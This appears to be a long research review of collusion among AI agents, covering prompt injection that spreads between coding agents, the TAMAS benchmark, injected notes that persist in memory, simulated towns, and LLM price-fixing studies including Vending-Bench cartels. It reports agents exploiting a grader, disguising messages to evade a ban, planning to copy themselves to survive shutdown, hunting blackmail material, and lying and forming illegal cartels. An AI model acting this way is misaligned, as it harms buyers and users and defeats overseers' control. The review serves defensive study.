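Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already shown that injected text could make GitHub Copilot and other coding agents loosen their own security settings. Some vendors responded by stopping agents from changing their own settings without permission. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a 2025 post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed that one agent could still change another's settings. An injected instruction makes Copilot write to the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code, adding a malicious server to the list of tools that Claude Code loads. The next time the programmer uses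 Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in return, so that each agent removes the other's restrictions. Rehberger demonstrated the first step, from Copilot to Claude Code, on video and described the return step as optional.

In a September comment on the post, Willison (2025) noted that blocking an agent from changing its own settings no longer protects it once several agents share a system. The vendors had not treated the other agent as a possible attacker, presumably because it belonged to a different company and the user had installed both.

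Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's security team did not consider the problem severe enough to fix immediately, though it might look into better protections. That position is partly reasonable, since the attack requires that an injection succeed first and that the programmer use both agents. But Rehberger says using both is common, and he stresses that the method isn't specific to these two products.

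### Agents with orders to collude

In all these cases, the attacker enters through a document or some other text that an agent reads. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker has already compromised two agents and tells them to work together. Their benchmark, TAMAS, consists of teams of four agents in each of five fields: news, education, finance, healthcare and law. It has 300 attack cases, 50 for each of six types:

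- direct prompt injection
- impersonation, which adds a false claim that someone in authority made the request
- indirect prompt injection through a tool's output
- a "Byzantine" agent, which returns false or useless results
- contradicting agents, two agents with similar jobs that give conflicting information to derail the task
- colluding agents

The researchers created the colluding agents by adding instructions to two agents' system prompts that told them to cooperate toward a harmful goal. Each had a malicious tool, and the attack counted as a success only if both used theirs. The researchers ran the benchmark on ten models with three AutoGen layouts and on seven models with two CrewAI layouts. In AutoGen's Swarm layout, the agent that has just acted picks the next one. The table gives averages over the models, calculated from the researchers' results for each model.

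| Layout | Direct injection succeeds | Indirect injection succeeds | Both colluding agents act | At least one acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator (Magentic-One) | 82% | 27% | 4% | 22% |
| AutoGen, fixed turns (Round Robin) | 79% | 56% | 13% | 34% |
| AutoGen, agents pick the next (Swarm) | 68% | 52% | 3% | 22% |
| CrewAI, orchestrator | 60% | 35% | 12% | 25% |
| CrewAI, fixed sequence | 52% | 43% | 8% | 30% |

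Collusion was by far the least successful of the attacks in this table. The agents hardly ever refused on AutoGen. The attack mostly failed because one or both agents never used the tool. Kavathekar and colleagues put the success rate at 2 to 16%, but their results for individual models run from 0 to 34%. The 34% is suspect because it requires both agents to act, yet they report that at least one acted in only 20% of cases for the same model and layout. They used a language model to judge some outcomes, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human judges.

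The differences between layouts fit the earlier hijacking results. On AutoGen, fixed turns were more vulnerable than an orchestrator to indirect injection and collusion, probably because every agent gets a turn, including malicious ones. With an orchestrator, a compromised agent can't act until the orchestrator selects it. This protection depends on the orchestrator itself not being compromised. Magentic-One had the highest attack success rate of all for direct injection, where the malicious order reaches the orchestrator as part of the user's request.

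One transcript shows how an orchestrator can spread an attack from one agent to a whole team. The user asked for the team to gather technology news, check it and post it on LinkedIn. In the injected sentence, the attacker named one agent and one tool, and asked for that agent to corrupt the collected data. GPT-4o, the orchestrator, treated both requests as parts of the same task and assigned the rest of the team to it. Under its plan, the team would collect the news, check the facts, corrupt them, write a post based on the corrupted version and publish it.

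### Whether hijacking is collusion

A natural objection is that none of this is collusion, because the agents in Costello's demonstration agreed on nothing. One attacker wrote the text and filed the ticket, and the agents were only instruments, like a clerk who believes a forged note. On this view, only the attacker worked against the company.

This is correct about blame, but the definition used here is based on behaviour, and the two ServiceNow agents meet it. The record-keeping agent acted because the sorting agent needed it to, and together they gave a user information that the access rules barred the user from seeing. They also pass the test suggested earlier, because one agent's conduct would change if the other's did.

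The coding agents are harder to classify. Claude Code's behavior depends on what Copilot wrote, but Copilot's behavior depends on Claude Code only if Claude Code writes back. One-way sabotage of another agent's settings is closer to an ordinary break-in than to coordination. The agents are clearly coordinating only when each frees the other.

The behavioural definition is useful here because each step can look legitimate on its own, as in the data theft that Lee and Tiwari describe. In Costello's demonstration, an administrator's permissions covered every action, so an investigator would have to compare the whole sequence with the original request to categorise a ticket. Investigators would need to make the same kind of comparison when agents collude without an attacker.

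The objection does identify a real difference in how the agents would behave later. Agents with a shared aim of their own could adapt when circumstances changed, recruit replacements and hide what they were doing, while hijacked agents might stop cooperating as soon as the attacker's text no longer covered the situation. There is very little evidence that hijacked agents can sustain a joint plan beyond that point. The closest test is TAMAS, in which two agents explicitly ordered to cooperate both completed one action each in only 3 to 13% of cases on average.

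The AutoGen team improvised a way around its own coding agent's refusal because it was trying to complete the legitimate task of showing the user a file's contents. The attack depended on that persistence. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a less scripted setting, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, persistent memory and control of a computer. Among the failures were unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, which requires no plan. Rehberger, who has shown that one agent can free another, considers agents that coordinate toward malicious goals "very plausible" but only in the long term.

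The experiments could also have missed such a plan. Triedman and colleagues had the code-running agent stop just before it ran the malicious program, and TAMAS mostly scores whether agents use a particular tool during one task. Neither could detect cooperation lasting days. Both also used models that are now one or more generations old.

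## How injected instructions survive in memory and shared stores

The hijacking tests ended after a single task, and an injected instruction often doesn't outlast the task either, because the agent starts the next one with an empty context window. But many agents now keep notes between tasks, such as files of facts and preferences or a searchable store of past documents. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) points out that this storage makes agents more useful but also opens a new route for prompt injection. An agent that saves hostile text can act on it days later, even after the page or email it came from is gone.

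### From a document to the agent's own knowledge

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice team a bill with a hidden sentence claiming that head office has exempted this supplier from order checks. A clerk happens to stop the payment. But the reading agent keeps notes on suppliers and has already written "exempt from order checks" beside this supplier's name. A month later the fraudster sends a second invoice with no hidden text. The agent looks up the supplier, finds its note and reports that no check is needed. A filter that scans incoming documents for injected instructions would find nothing in the second invoice.

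An agent's note that repeats a hidden instruction is more dangerous than the original text because the note doesn't show where the instruction came from. A careful model could distrust the original because it came from an outside document, but the note is in the agent's own records and its own words. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking partly by style, so a model probably accepts its own summary as its own knowledge more easily than it would accept the original text.

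Storage also lets an attacker wait for the right task. As an invented example, suppose the note is relevant to one task in fifty and the agent does 20 tasks a day. The chance that the agent has retrieved the note at least once after n tasks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 33% after one day and 94% after a week.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) used a unique token to track injected text through four stages in 950 runs. They call the stages exposed, persisted, relayed and executed, and they tracked each one because designers can't tell from a single success-or-failure result where to strengthen a system. But the method may miss cases like the invoice note. If an agent saves a summary instead of a copy, the token can disappear while the instruction survives.

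Morris II, the email worm mentioned earlier, was an early demonstration of persistence. It targets assistants that store incoming mail in a database and search it when drafting replies. The worm's email stays in the database until a search retrieves it, then makes the assistant copy the email's text into the reply. The recipient's assistant stores that reply in its own database, where the process can repeat. The OpenClaw attack also depended on storage.

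### Who can write, who reads and how long the text lasts

The danger depends partly on where the text is stored.

| | Private memory | Shared document store | Public forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The agent, which may copy from anything it reads | Every agent on the team, and any outsider whose document an agent files | Anyone who can get an account |
| Who reads | The same agent in later tasks | Every agent whose search matches the text | Any agent that visits |
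| How long the text lasts | Until the agent or its operator deletes it | Until someone deletes it, or longer if agents have copied it into their notes | Often indefinitely, though newer posts soon bury it |

Hostile text in a shared store can affect many agents for a long time. Text in private memory can also last, but it affects one agent, while a forum post may reach many agents only briefly. Agents have reason to trust a shared store because their teammates wrote its contents.

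An experiment at Google DeepMind, described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), shows how quickly a shared store can change a group's behaviour. A hundred agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems and pooled what they learned in a library. They solved 37 problems correctly in the first hour. Then one agent found a way to cheat the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. DeepMind classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which ignored their prompts and took actions such as using the trick, and 5% as converts, which did the same after hesitating. No attacker was involved, but one who could write to such a library would reach the same agents just as quickly.

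### Eight towns and three attacks

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence AI published the results of Emergence World 2, an experiment in which agents had private notes, mailboxes and a public billboard. The most detailed press accounts are Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) and a report by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

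The company built eight simulated towns, each with ten agents. The towns started with the same roles, buildings and more than 120 tools, and differed only in the model that ran the agents. Seven towns used one model each (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix of models. Agents needed credits to restore their energy, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero for 24 hours. Agents could earn credits through work that the community voted to recognise, or steal them using the payment tool's theft mode.

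Most towns ran for 16 days, and the mixed one ran for 21. Grok's town collapsed on the fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy. Only the other seven towns faced the attacks, and none resisted all three.

The first attack, on days 4 to 7, was a prompt injection in three waves. In the first wave, an anonymous message linked to a web page that promised free credits and supplied code for the agents to run. In the second, a similar message appeared to come from a fellow resident. In the third, the message itself contained the code. Agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned the others, but some agents still opened the link, ran the code or saved it.

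The attack did the most damage in Gemini's town. All ten agents encountered it, and one identified it within minutes. Another used the code to rewrite the town's database and raise its own balance. Three days later, the same agent burned down the bank because it believed, much as the attacker's page suggested, that the fire would create new money through a system error. Town funds went to accounts the attacker had named, and internal data went to an outside server. Even the agent that had identified the attack later copied its style to trick other agents out of money.

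No town removed the hostile text afterwards. Three of Mistral's agents had saved the database code and the address for leaking data in their long-term notes as "valuable technical documentation". In Gemini's town, an agent tried to open the attacker's link about 46 hours after the campaign ended, but the page was already offline. As the science site Techno-Science notes, a check right after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. According to Qubit, the agent found the link in an old message. Hostile text can therefore persist in a mailbox that nobody clears, even if no agent decides to save it.

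On day 10, the agents received a false memo in the town hall's name, which said that human lawmakers planned to shut down advanced AI, including the town. No town's agents checked the claim before acting. Within 78 minutes, Gemini's agents had passed the first of six constitutional amendments, and they also voted to dissolve the bank. Claude's agents took two days to refute the memo publicly.

DeepSeek's agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but it had little effect. Over the next five days, agents in that town referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had posted the correction. A likely reason is that a correction only adds text to the agents' records, so the false version stays there and later searches can still retrieve it.

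The third attack, on day 13, tested whether agents would misuse information from one another's memories. Agents were given a search tool that let them read the others' private diaries and notes, which were openly labeled as coming from a breach. Nine of Gemini's agents ran 185 searches, but one agent ran 140 of them. One of Qwen's agents said it put integrity first, then searched others' files six times for secrets and blackmail material. GPT-5.5's agents ran only eleven searches, and in each, an agent was checking what had leaked about itself. One of them publicly promised not to look for blackmail material, and another offered a reward for proof that anyone had used leaked material in a vote.

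The differences between the towns are weak evidence about the models. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers themselves warned that they ran each town only once, so the results show that these behaviours are possible but not how common they are. They also designed the environment to expose weaknesses. An offer of free credits is unusually tempting when agents are deleted for running out of them, and few companies would give an agent a tool for arson.

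The attacks may not have caused all the damage. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's account of a study it released in May, describes no staged attacks, yet a town of Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days. The newer Gemini agents might also have burned down a bank even without the attacker's page. Comparing them with a town that wasn't attacked would have helped to settle this, but the press accounts mention no such town.

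The two studies also found that an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour, though in opposite directions. In the May study, Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but committed some in a mixed one. In the later study, some agents that had taken dozens or hundreds of harmful or unwanted actions a day in single-model towns almost stopped in the mixed town.

Emergence AI concludes that the surrounding system, rather than an agent's judgement, should prevent agents from running outside code, paying unknown accounts or saving a stranger's text in their notes. The company sells services based on this approach, as Qubit points out, and it had already argued for formally verified safety systems after the May study. Its commercial interest doesn't undermine the observation that recognising an attack failed to stop it, and others can check the public data.

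### Did the agents collude?

In the Semafor news article *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, Angelo (2026) reported that agents can "easily team up" to get around safety restrictions. Most results of the three attacks don't support that claim. The agent that burned down the bank, the one that reopened the link and the ones that read others' diaries seem to have acted alone. Three Mistral agents saved the same code, but they ran on the same model and received the same messages, so each could have done it independently. The Gemini agent that cheated its neighbours was working against them.

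The false memo led agents to coordinate by voting together on amendments, but voting was the town's normal procedure, and the agents were responding to false information. Gemini's agents also agreed to copy themselves to a parallel world at 8 p.m. to survive the shutdown. This could have been collusion against the people running the simulation, but the parallel world didn't exist and the agents never tried to build it.

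The best evidence of collusion comes from Claude's town and is unrelated to the attacks. While analysing the town's economy, the agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. The researchers imposed four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt, but the agents kept their shared goal. According to Gazzetta's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, the agents stopped using the word "contact" after the ban and disguised their messages to continue in secret.

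The agents' conduct after the ban meets the behavioural definition of collusion, because they worked together, unprompted, toward something their operator had forbidden. Memory may help explain why the goal lasted, since a new line in the system prompt doesn't erase the plans agents have already written in their diaries and messages. When the researchers blocked outside contact, the agents adopted a collective "vow of silence" and sent each other about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working.

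The agents' shared jargon is a form of coordination and can make them harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that they were hiding anything. Several press reports also treated this private language as suspicious. According to Gazzetta, more than 40 to 55% of messages in the Gemini, GPT and Claude towns were incomprehensible. The known phrases are fairly ordinary. GPT-5.5's agents used "clean null" for a check that had found nothing, and Mistral's agents wrote "the ledger remembers who" 4,927 times to mean that nobody escapes accountability. The disguised messages in Claude's town are much better evidence of concealment than the jargon.

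"Collude" is therefore a fair description of one town's behaviour. "Easily" has little support, because the researchers ran that town once.

### Moltbook: agents among strangers

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. Agents that visit the forum read text from strangers, and any of that text could contain an injected instruction.

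*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Prompt injection made up 3.7% of the attacks the researchers identified, compared with 31.9% for social engineering (manipulation by persuasion or deceit). Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal content.

The percentages show how common each kind of attack was on the forum, not how often agents complied, so they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that social engineering works far better there than prompt injection. Engagement is also ambiguous, because a reply may be a warning. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language encouraging some action, but such language could include harmless advice.

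The agents also appeared to organise themselves. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that they developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. One widely shared theme was "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about memory and identity. But the agents rarely had sustained exchanges. Only 4.1% of interaction was reciprocal, and 88.8% of comments were shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the activity is mostly a thin imitation of human social media. Agents that repeat a popular theme are influencing one another, but to act jointly they would have to respond to what the others do.

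It is also unclear how much of this behaviour came from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes more than two million registered agents and no human users. Yet *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that early reporting implied that the site had weak or no checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites reports that the site had exposed 1.5 million API keys (credentials that programs use to access a service) and that its open database let anyone take control of any agent.

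Even a post that an agent wrote may reflect its owner's wishes, because an owner can tell an agent to found a religion. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public posts alone are not enough to distinguish human prompting from the agents' own choices. Researchers would also need the agents' instructions and private logs.

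## Price collusion between agents told to compete

Pricing experiments avoid the uncertainty about Moltbook because the researchers write every agent's instructions and keep every log. They usually tell each agent to maximise its own profit, say nothing about cooperation and watch the price. Helping to keep prices high counts as collusion under the behavioural definition, even though an agent that does so may be doing what its operator wants, because the agents share a market, which is supposed to make sellers compete for buyers.

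### One round of the Bertrand game

Economists often model price competition with the Bertrand game. Several sellers offer the same product and pay the same cost for it. Each sets a price without seeing the others' prices, and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. If sellers tie for the lowest price, they split the buyers equally.

Suppose three sellers pay 10 per unit for a product, and 300 buyers will each pay up to 20 for one. If all three sellers charge 20, each serves 100 buyers and earns 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000. A seller that charges 19.99 instead gets all 300 buyers and earns almost 3,000. The other two have the same incentive, and at any price well above cost a seller can gain by going a cent lower, so the price falls to about 10, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no seller can do better by changing only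 its own price. In the experiments below, researchers use the Nash equilibrium price as the competitive price and compare the agents' prices with it.

### When repetition sustains a high price

Sellers that meet every round can punish a price cut. Suppose all three charge 20 until anyone undercuts, then charge 10 forever. Each seller can either earn 1,000 every round or, by undercutting, earn about 3,000 once and nothing afterwards.

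The better choice depends on how much the seller values later rounds. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. The value of colluding forever is

1,000 + 1,000d + 1,000d² + … = 1,000 ÷ (1 − d)

This is at least 3,000 if d is at least 2/3. For n sellers with a joint profit of P per round, colluding pays if

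(P ÷ n) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ P, or d ≥ 1 − 1/n

P cancels out, so only the number of sellers matters. With eight sellers, each seller's share falls to 375 a round, but undercutting still brings in about 3,000, so d must be at least 7/8.

The calculation assumes that rivals notice a price cut immediately. If they take k rounds to notice, the undercutter has the whole market for those rounds and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For three sellers and a delay of two rounds, d must be at least 0.82 instead of 0.67. A public price list helps buyers find the cheapest seller, but it also helps sellers catch an undercutter quickly.

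Meeting the condition makes a high price possible but doesn't guarantee it. Charging 10 in every round is also an equilibrium for any value of d, so the sellers still have to arrive at the same high price. In theory, they can't sustain a high price if they know which round is last. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so everyone undercuts then. That removes the punishment for cutting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

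### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, depending on the experiment. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that everyone paid 10, so "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic ran the game without direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also describes as collusion.

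The first result is strong evidence because the agents put their agreement in writing. The second is much harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say what price the agents matched. Competing sellers in a Bertrand game also end up with identical prices, at or near cost. With a wholesale price of 10, matching at 20 would suggest collusion, while matching at 10.01 would suggest competition.

Anthropic also doesn't report the number of runs, the model name, the profits or a competitive baseline for this experiment. It doesn't say whether eight agents colluded less than three did, as the theory predicts. We therefore know that the agents can collude quickly, but not how often they do or how much it costs buyers.

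Anthropic's agents did not always cooperate in games with a similar structure. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting (betraying the other) but both lose if both defect, the agents could communicate, but they all defected at the same time and reduced their own rewards.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Software had learned to keep prices high before anyone tested language models as sellers. Calvano and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Their two sellers offered slightly different products, so a small price cut won over only some buyers, and the competitive price was above cost. The programs could communicate only through prices, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for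 a while before returning to the high price.

That was more a proof of concept than a warning about actual shops. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such programs need long and costly training, and that competitors can easily exploit them. Language models come already trained, so the researchers tested whether they would collude in the same market.

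In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. Neither was told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was a program. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged 1.92.

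Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The average price under the second was 1.69.

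An operator could easily write the first version without any thought of collusion, and asking the model wouldn't reveal the risk. When the researchers asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether that version would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

The agents' plans may be one reason for the high prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, the researchers went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The plans therefore influence prices, but each change is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

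Evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. When a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round with the first version of the instructions, and by about a fifth of a cent with the second. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, but it is very mild compared with the textbook threat to give up all future profit. But their estimate averages over ordinary price movements, so it could miss a harsher reaction to a large cut.

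The agents also didn't respond to impatience as the theory predicts. In 12 further runs, the researchers told them that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make the one-off gain from undercutting more attractive. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction. The researchers didn't specify how much better earlier profit was, so this isn't a precise test of the discount factor, but it suggests that the agents weren't doing anything like the calculation above.

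Most of these results come from a 2023 model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive price. The effect of wording and the role of price-war concerns have not been retested on a newer model.

### Dividing markets and rigging auctions

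Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents run two firms that made two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm could. The agents chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that each firm withdrew from the product the other made more cheaply, without any communication. Competitors would also specialise to some extent, so this is collusion only to the extent that the firms withdrew further than competitors would. These models are old, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2026 with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

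In auctions, bidders can collude by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, where competition should push bids up to the full value. As with prices, the outcome depended largely on one sentence in the instructions. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often averaged 0.6%.

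Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied collusion in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers. A separate forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes eight-round auctions in which the agents could send messages. All the models tested used the messages to negotiate and enforce price floors, though nothing in their prompts suggested doing so. The post is informal evidence, but its result is similar to what Anthropic found with a private channel.

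### Four models in one market

Real competitors may well buy their pricing agents from different companies. If sellers collude partly because identical models make similar choices, mixing models should lower prices. Lee tested this with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The agents could not communicate and were told that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

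The market was the same as Calvano's except for the number of sellers, which changed the competitive price to 1.33 and the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee measured collusion by profit:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds.

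| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
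| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models in the mixture mattered more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and prices came down from there. Gemini settled a few cents above its competitors, which tended to raise prices across the market, but it didn't benefit most because the competitors' lower prices won them more of the buyers.

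The market with one seller of each model was close to competitive. This is the best evidence for mixing models, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures.

Lee's results also complicate the idea that worry about price wars keeps prices high. DeepSeek's agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude's in only 4%, yet Claude's markets were far more collusive. DeepSeek's agents were also quicker to cut their prices after a competitor undercut them. Half of their runs ended near the competitive price after a price war of successive one-cent cuts.

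### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, requires agents to do more than set prices. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In the July 2026 round, according to TechFeed, the agents knew their competitors were AI systems but not which models, because they went by human pseudonyms.

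Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention to the Arena in February 2026. Futurism reported that the model had formed a price-fixing cartel, and Claude World, an unofficial site that summarises Andon Labs' account, says the model recruited all three of its competitors. It organised the cartel even though, unlike the agents in the pricing experiments, it had many other ways to make money, such as negotiating with suppliers.

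According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the behaviour to a combination of its training on business tasks and its training to resist hostile agents. A model with this training lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened competitors and refused refunds in the Arena. Anderson writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported in its 28 May post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. It no longer found deception. Removing the training may therefore have reduced collusion without ending it. Even the reduction is hard to attribute to the training change, because model releases differ in many ways and nobody has published a comparison of two models that differ only in this training. Opus 4.8 also made less money than its predecessors, perhaps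 because cartels and lies had been profitable, or perhaps because the model lost some business skill when the training was removed.

In June, however, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

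In July, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. This is the temptation to undercut in the one-round Bertrand game, since Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to win its competitors' customers.

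TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

Anthropic's training also can't be the whole explanation, since Sol, which made the proposal, is another company's model. The harm is harder to judge because the truces broke down. A price floor that fails within a day costs buyers very little, so how long cartels last matters more than how many form.

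### Collusion or poor play

High prices in an experiment could just mean that the agents are bad at pricing. Lee recounts that researchers raised this objection to the Q-learning results. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs can get stuck at high prices because they haven't explored enough alternatives. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on whether a program learns from prices it didn't try.

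Some language models clearly play badly. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT agents, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above what a monopolist would charge. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, the price all the agents happened to open with, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An agent's talk of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that it has found a profitable way to collude.

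Even the profitable high prices may have lasted in large part because of inertia. If three sellers hold the monopoly price of 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. In the textbook game, punishment by the other sellers makes this unprofitable in the long run. But after round 30, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. Many of these undercuts may have been too small to be worth a response. Still, a seller that noticed this passivity could probably have undercut the others and kept most of the gain.

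Outside a laboratory, high prices could last longer if sellers punished cheats, because a cartel that does so can survive a clever competitor. Sellers that merely fail to react invite one. Until that competitor arrives, the difference doesn't matter to buyers. Customers of the four GPT agents paid more than a monopolist would have charged, even though the agents earned less than competing sellers would have.

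Poor play can't explain the explicit agreements. Anthropic's agents negotiated price floors with the stated aim of avoiding a price war, and Arena agents emailed each other to propose floors. The evidence for collusion is much stronger where agents can send messages than where they can only see prices.

Another objection is that these markets are too small and simple. The sellers usually have identical costs, no new competitor ever enters, and an agent that sees little except other sellers' prices can do little but react to them. Fish and colleagues answered part of this by adding random changes in demand, giving one seller a better product, and pairing agents with different instructions. Prices stayed above the competitive level each time. Lee's use of four sellers also helps answer the objection, since collusion should be harder with four than with two. But Fish and colleagues acknowledge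 that their market leaves out many complexities of real ones. They also think it plausible that models pick up collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and research. If so, a model may be most likely to recognise the situation in a simple laboratory market.

Field evidence exists only for older kinds of pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations in places with just two competitors. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Better price-setting alone should have raised a single adopter's margins too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition between the two programs. Musolff (2022) also found price changes on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

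Comparable data on language models may follow, since Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have recently adopted generative AI for pricing. Regulators might find it difficult to act on such data, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Anthropic's agents wrote one down when they had a private channel, but there was none when they had only the listings board.

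## Collusion within teams told to cooperate

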